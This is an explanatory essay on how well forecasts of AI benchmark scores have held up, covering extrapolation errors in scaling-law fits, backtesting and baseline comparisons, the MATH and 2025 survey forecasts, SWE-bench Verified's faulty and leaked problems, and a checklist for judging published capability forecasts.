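Suppose five training runs, with budgets from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs, have exactly the losses that the re-fitted Chinchilla formula predicts for the best split of compute between model size and training data. A forecaster who ignores the irreducible loss fits a straight line to these losses on logarithmic axes and gets an R² of 0.991. At 300 times the largest budget, the line predicts a loss of 1.71, which is below the formula's irreducible loss of 1.82. The formula predicts 1.93.

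R² gave no warning because of how it is defined:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is calculated only from the runs used in the fit. Spreading those runs over a wide range increases their total variation, so a slight but systematic bend away from the fitted trend barely lowers R². But extrapolating the fit by a factor of 300 makes the forecast badly wrong because of the same bend.

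The forecaster would have found the problem by hiding the largest runs. Predicting the middle run from the other four gives an error of 0.9 percent, while predicting the largest run from the three smallest gives an error of 2.9 percent. A run picked at random usually falls between fitted runs in size, so predicting it requires no extrapolation. Shen's team saw the same difference in chess, where the error more than doubled when they left out the largest models instead of single runs.

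Changing the window also reveals the bend, since the slope is −0.044 for the three smallest runs and −0.032 for the three largest. Changing the formula matters even more, because adding a floor moves the prediction from 1.71 to 1.93. If the data are noisy, both formulas might fit about equally well, and the forecaster should then report both predictions. The forecaster should also report the backtest's extrapolation factor, which was 10 here, compared with 300 for the forecast.

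### Baselines, registration and intervals

A useful forecast should beat two simple rivals, one that leaves the score where it is and one that extends the recent trend. A convenient measure is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast)/(error of the baseline)

which is 0 when the forecast does no better than the baseline and negative when it does worse. In April 2025, the AI 2027 scenario predicted 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, from a starting point of 72. The best actual score was 74.5, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The forecast missed by 10.5 points and "no change" would have missed by 2.5, which gives a skill of −3.2.

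Registering a forecast means publishing it before the result exists, as Marin did for Delphi's loss. Doing so stops the forecaster from choosing, even unconsciously, the formula that matches the result. The record should contain the numbers as well as a chart. The AI Futures Project found that coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from its April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.

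A forecast about a benchmark also has to specify the version, the tools, the number of attempts and who measures the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that an upgrade of its testing software, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised models' scores significantly. Vague wording can also make a forecast impossible to score. The team behind Humanity's Last Exam had called a score above 50 percent by the end of 2025 "plausible", which is not a probability. The best score in Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, from February 2026, was 48.4 percent. Even the forecaster can be unsure whether a prediction failed. The forecaster behind Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, decided months later that the prediction had clearly failed, and then found the case more ambiguous.

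The outcome also has to be observable, unlike the unpublished RL compute behind Ord's and Epoch's forecasts.

Checking a forecaster's stated intervals takes many separate outcomes. If 80 percent intervals are well calibrated, about 16 of 20 should contain the result, give or take two. With only five forecasts, all five would contain it about a third of the time, so a perfect record is weak evidence of calibration. Width also matters, because a very wide interval is likely to contain the result but is of little use.

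### The MATH forecasts

The best-known early test used MATH, a set of competition math problems. In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9 percent of them. The Berkeley group that had released the benchmark paid forecasters to predict the best score as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters' central predictions were 12.7 percent for 2022, 21 for 2023, 31 for 2024 and 52 for 2025.

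The 2022 result was 50.3 percent, roughly the level expected in 2025. A participant who commented on *AI forecasting one year in* noted that the website limited how wide a distribution could be, but thought the result would very likely have been above their own 95th percentile even without that limit.

Changes in algorithms and elicitation (the prompts, tools and repeated attempts used to get a good score from a model) explain most of this error. The only results available in 2021 came from fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3 without written-out reasoning. Google's Minerva, which held the 2022 record, had further training on mathematical text, wrote out its steps and chose answers by majority vote. Extending the 2021 trend would not have accounted for any of these three changes.

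Forecasters did better the following year, when the record reached 69.6 percent. That score was well within the ranges expected by the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and by the exercise's organizer. It was also within the paid forecasters' range, but their forecast for MMLU was again far too low.

A forecast's accuracy means little unless we know when the forecast was made. A Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8 percent, the record as of 1 January 2025. The crowd's final forecast was 95 percent, but the question stayed open until the day it resolved, so forecasters could simply update to the latest published score.

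A larger comparison comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on questions of many kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
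|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions that had resolved, including those on climate and weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat either a forecast of "no change" or a simple trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend. The two baselines had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. They would have done worse on the AI questions alone.

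### Six methods tested on 38 models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran a proper backtest before making their forecast. They compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score, starting from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two of the six go straight to the score with a sigmoid. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, z, and then convert it to a score, y:

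z = c·x + d, y = σ(e·z + f)

Here x is the date or the logarithm of compute, and z is either Elo or PC-1. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. PC-1 is the single number that best summarizes a model's scores across several benchmarks.

They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Only models that set a new record counted towards the error. These are the typical errors over six benchmarks, in percentage points:

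| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicts performance well, presumably because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. But the ranking is based on few record-setting models, and some test windows were only two months long, whereas the forecast itself, published in February 2025, looked almost a year ahead. For that forecast, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then scores from Elo, since nearly all leading models had an Elo rating.

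They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, because elicitation matters so much there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with their own simple set-up and 62.2 percent with the best public one. For January 2026 they predicted 54 percent with little elicitation and 87 percent with more. (A summary in the same paper has 55 and 85.)

### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of a survey of 421 people, taken around the turn of 2025. The survey covered the same benchmarks, so its results can serve as a comparison. Cybench tests cybersecurity competition tasks, and OSWorld tests simple tasks on a computer. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 1 is the level of human experts.

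| Benchmark | Score at the start | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey clearly outperformed a forecast of "no change" on four of the five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it missed by 7.1 points, compared with 9.2 for "no change", a skill score of only 0.23.

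The errors have different causes. The underestimates probably didn't come from models using more compute than expected, because the AI Futures Project thinks no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. The group is very unsure of this, since companies reveal so little.

On Cybench, elicitation was probably the largest factor in the formula's error. Pimpale's team had noticed that few people had yet tried to get high scores on this test, so their "more elicitation" data showed little of what was possible. Survey respondents erred for different reasons. Many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, and some did not extrapolate the existing trend at all.

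The formula's forecast for RE-Bench was far too low, for reasons the forecasters had given in advance. They had no scores from well-elicited models, and they had fitted the formula mostly to models from before the switch to reasoning, so elicitation and algorithms both contributed to the error. They expected models to match the experts around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The interval was correct but too wide to be much help. The result of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks.

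The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low, and those made after it were somewhat too high. Differences in measured scores also added some error. The 24 percent came from OpenAI's tests, but Epoch AI, whose measurements determined the final result, never got more than 18.7 percent from o3.

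Respondents who made low forecasts for OSWorld often argued that language models were weak at using images, but much of the test turned out not to need a graphical interface. Its maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

The survey's 80 percent intervals contained the result 81 percent of the time on average, ranging from 70 to 87 percent depending on the benchmark. This is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because the 684 intervals were tested against only five outcomes.

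### SWE-bench Verified after January 2026

The forecast with more elicitation was 6 points too high in January 2026, but its date for reaching 90 percent was close. Pimpale and colleagues expected that around March 2026, and Anthropic reported 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The record had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to February, then jumped 13 points with one model. A smooth curve cannot predict such jumps, so a forecast for a particular month can miss by several points even when the trend is right.

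The benchmark's flaws make both numbers hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that o3 did not reliably solve and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, such as tests that require a function name not given in the problem. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If those were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, which would explain the slow progress up to February.

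Claude Mythos Preview must then have passed around 50 of the 82. Skilful guessing could account for some of those passes, but leaked solutions are another explanation. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Anthropic tested for memorization by removing every problem that any of the models it compared might have memorized, and the new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. This is good evidence that the new model was much better than the old one, but weaker evidence that a score of 93.9 percent reflects the ability a forecaster in early 2025 would have inferred from it.

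OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The best scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

The forecast with little elicitation was too low, though nobody repeated the original set-up in January 2026 to measure by how much. GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, scored 59.9 percent on a leaderboard that gives models only a command line. Pimpale's team expected 90 percent with little elicitation in January 2028, but Claude Opus 5 had reached 97 percent with a deliberately minimal set-up by 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. Better algorithms are the most likely reason, since developers now train models to work as agents and an elaborate set-up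 adds less. Leaked solutions may also have raised scores.

### What a correct score forecast leaves out

An accurate forecast of a model's score can still mislead people about how dependable the model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent (range 80.5 to 92.4) when they had to get every variant in a family right on repeated tries.

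Part of this drop comes from requiring more correct answers. Four tries at each of four variants make 16 answers, and a model that independently gets each one right 97 percent of the time would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. The models did better than that, so their mistakes must cluster on particular prompts. Clustered mistakes are easier for someone automating a task to deal with than random ones, provided they can find out which prompts are affected.

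Google's researchers built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so the test concentrates on known weaknesses and the 86 percent does not estimate reliability on everyday questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. The gap between single-try and consistent scores may therefore be smaller in a forecast about written mathematics. The gap can also shrink with time. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly on the test over the previous six months.

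Score forecasts also leave out economic effects. The survey respondents who predicted benchmark scores well expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of their 80 percent intervals contained the actual figure.

Accuracy in predicting benchmark scores also does not show whose long-range views to trust. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk in the 2022 tournament.

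### A checklist for published claims

Before relying on a claim about future reasoning gains, a reader can do the following:

- Write down the exact outcome: which version of which test, by what date, with what tools and how many attempts. If that is impossible, the claim cannot fail.
- Look for a probability or an interval, and for the forecaster's earlier ones.
- Compare the extrapolation factor with the largest one at which anyone has tested the method. For forecasts based on dates, compare the time spans instead.
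- Check that the backtest hid the largest or newest models.
- Work out what "no change" and a straight trend would have predicted.
- Ask whether another reasonable formula or fitting window gives a very different answer.
- List the sources of progress that the method cannot register, such as a new training recipe or better elicitation.
- Find out whether the test has faulty or leaked questions, and how much room is left at the top.
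- Decide whether the intended use needs one success in several tries or the right answer every time.
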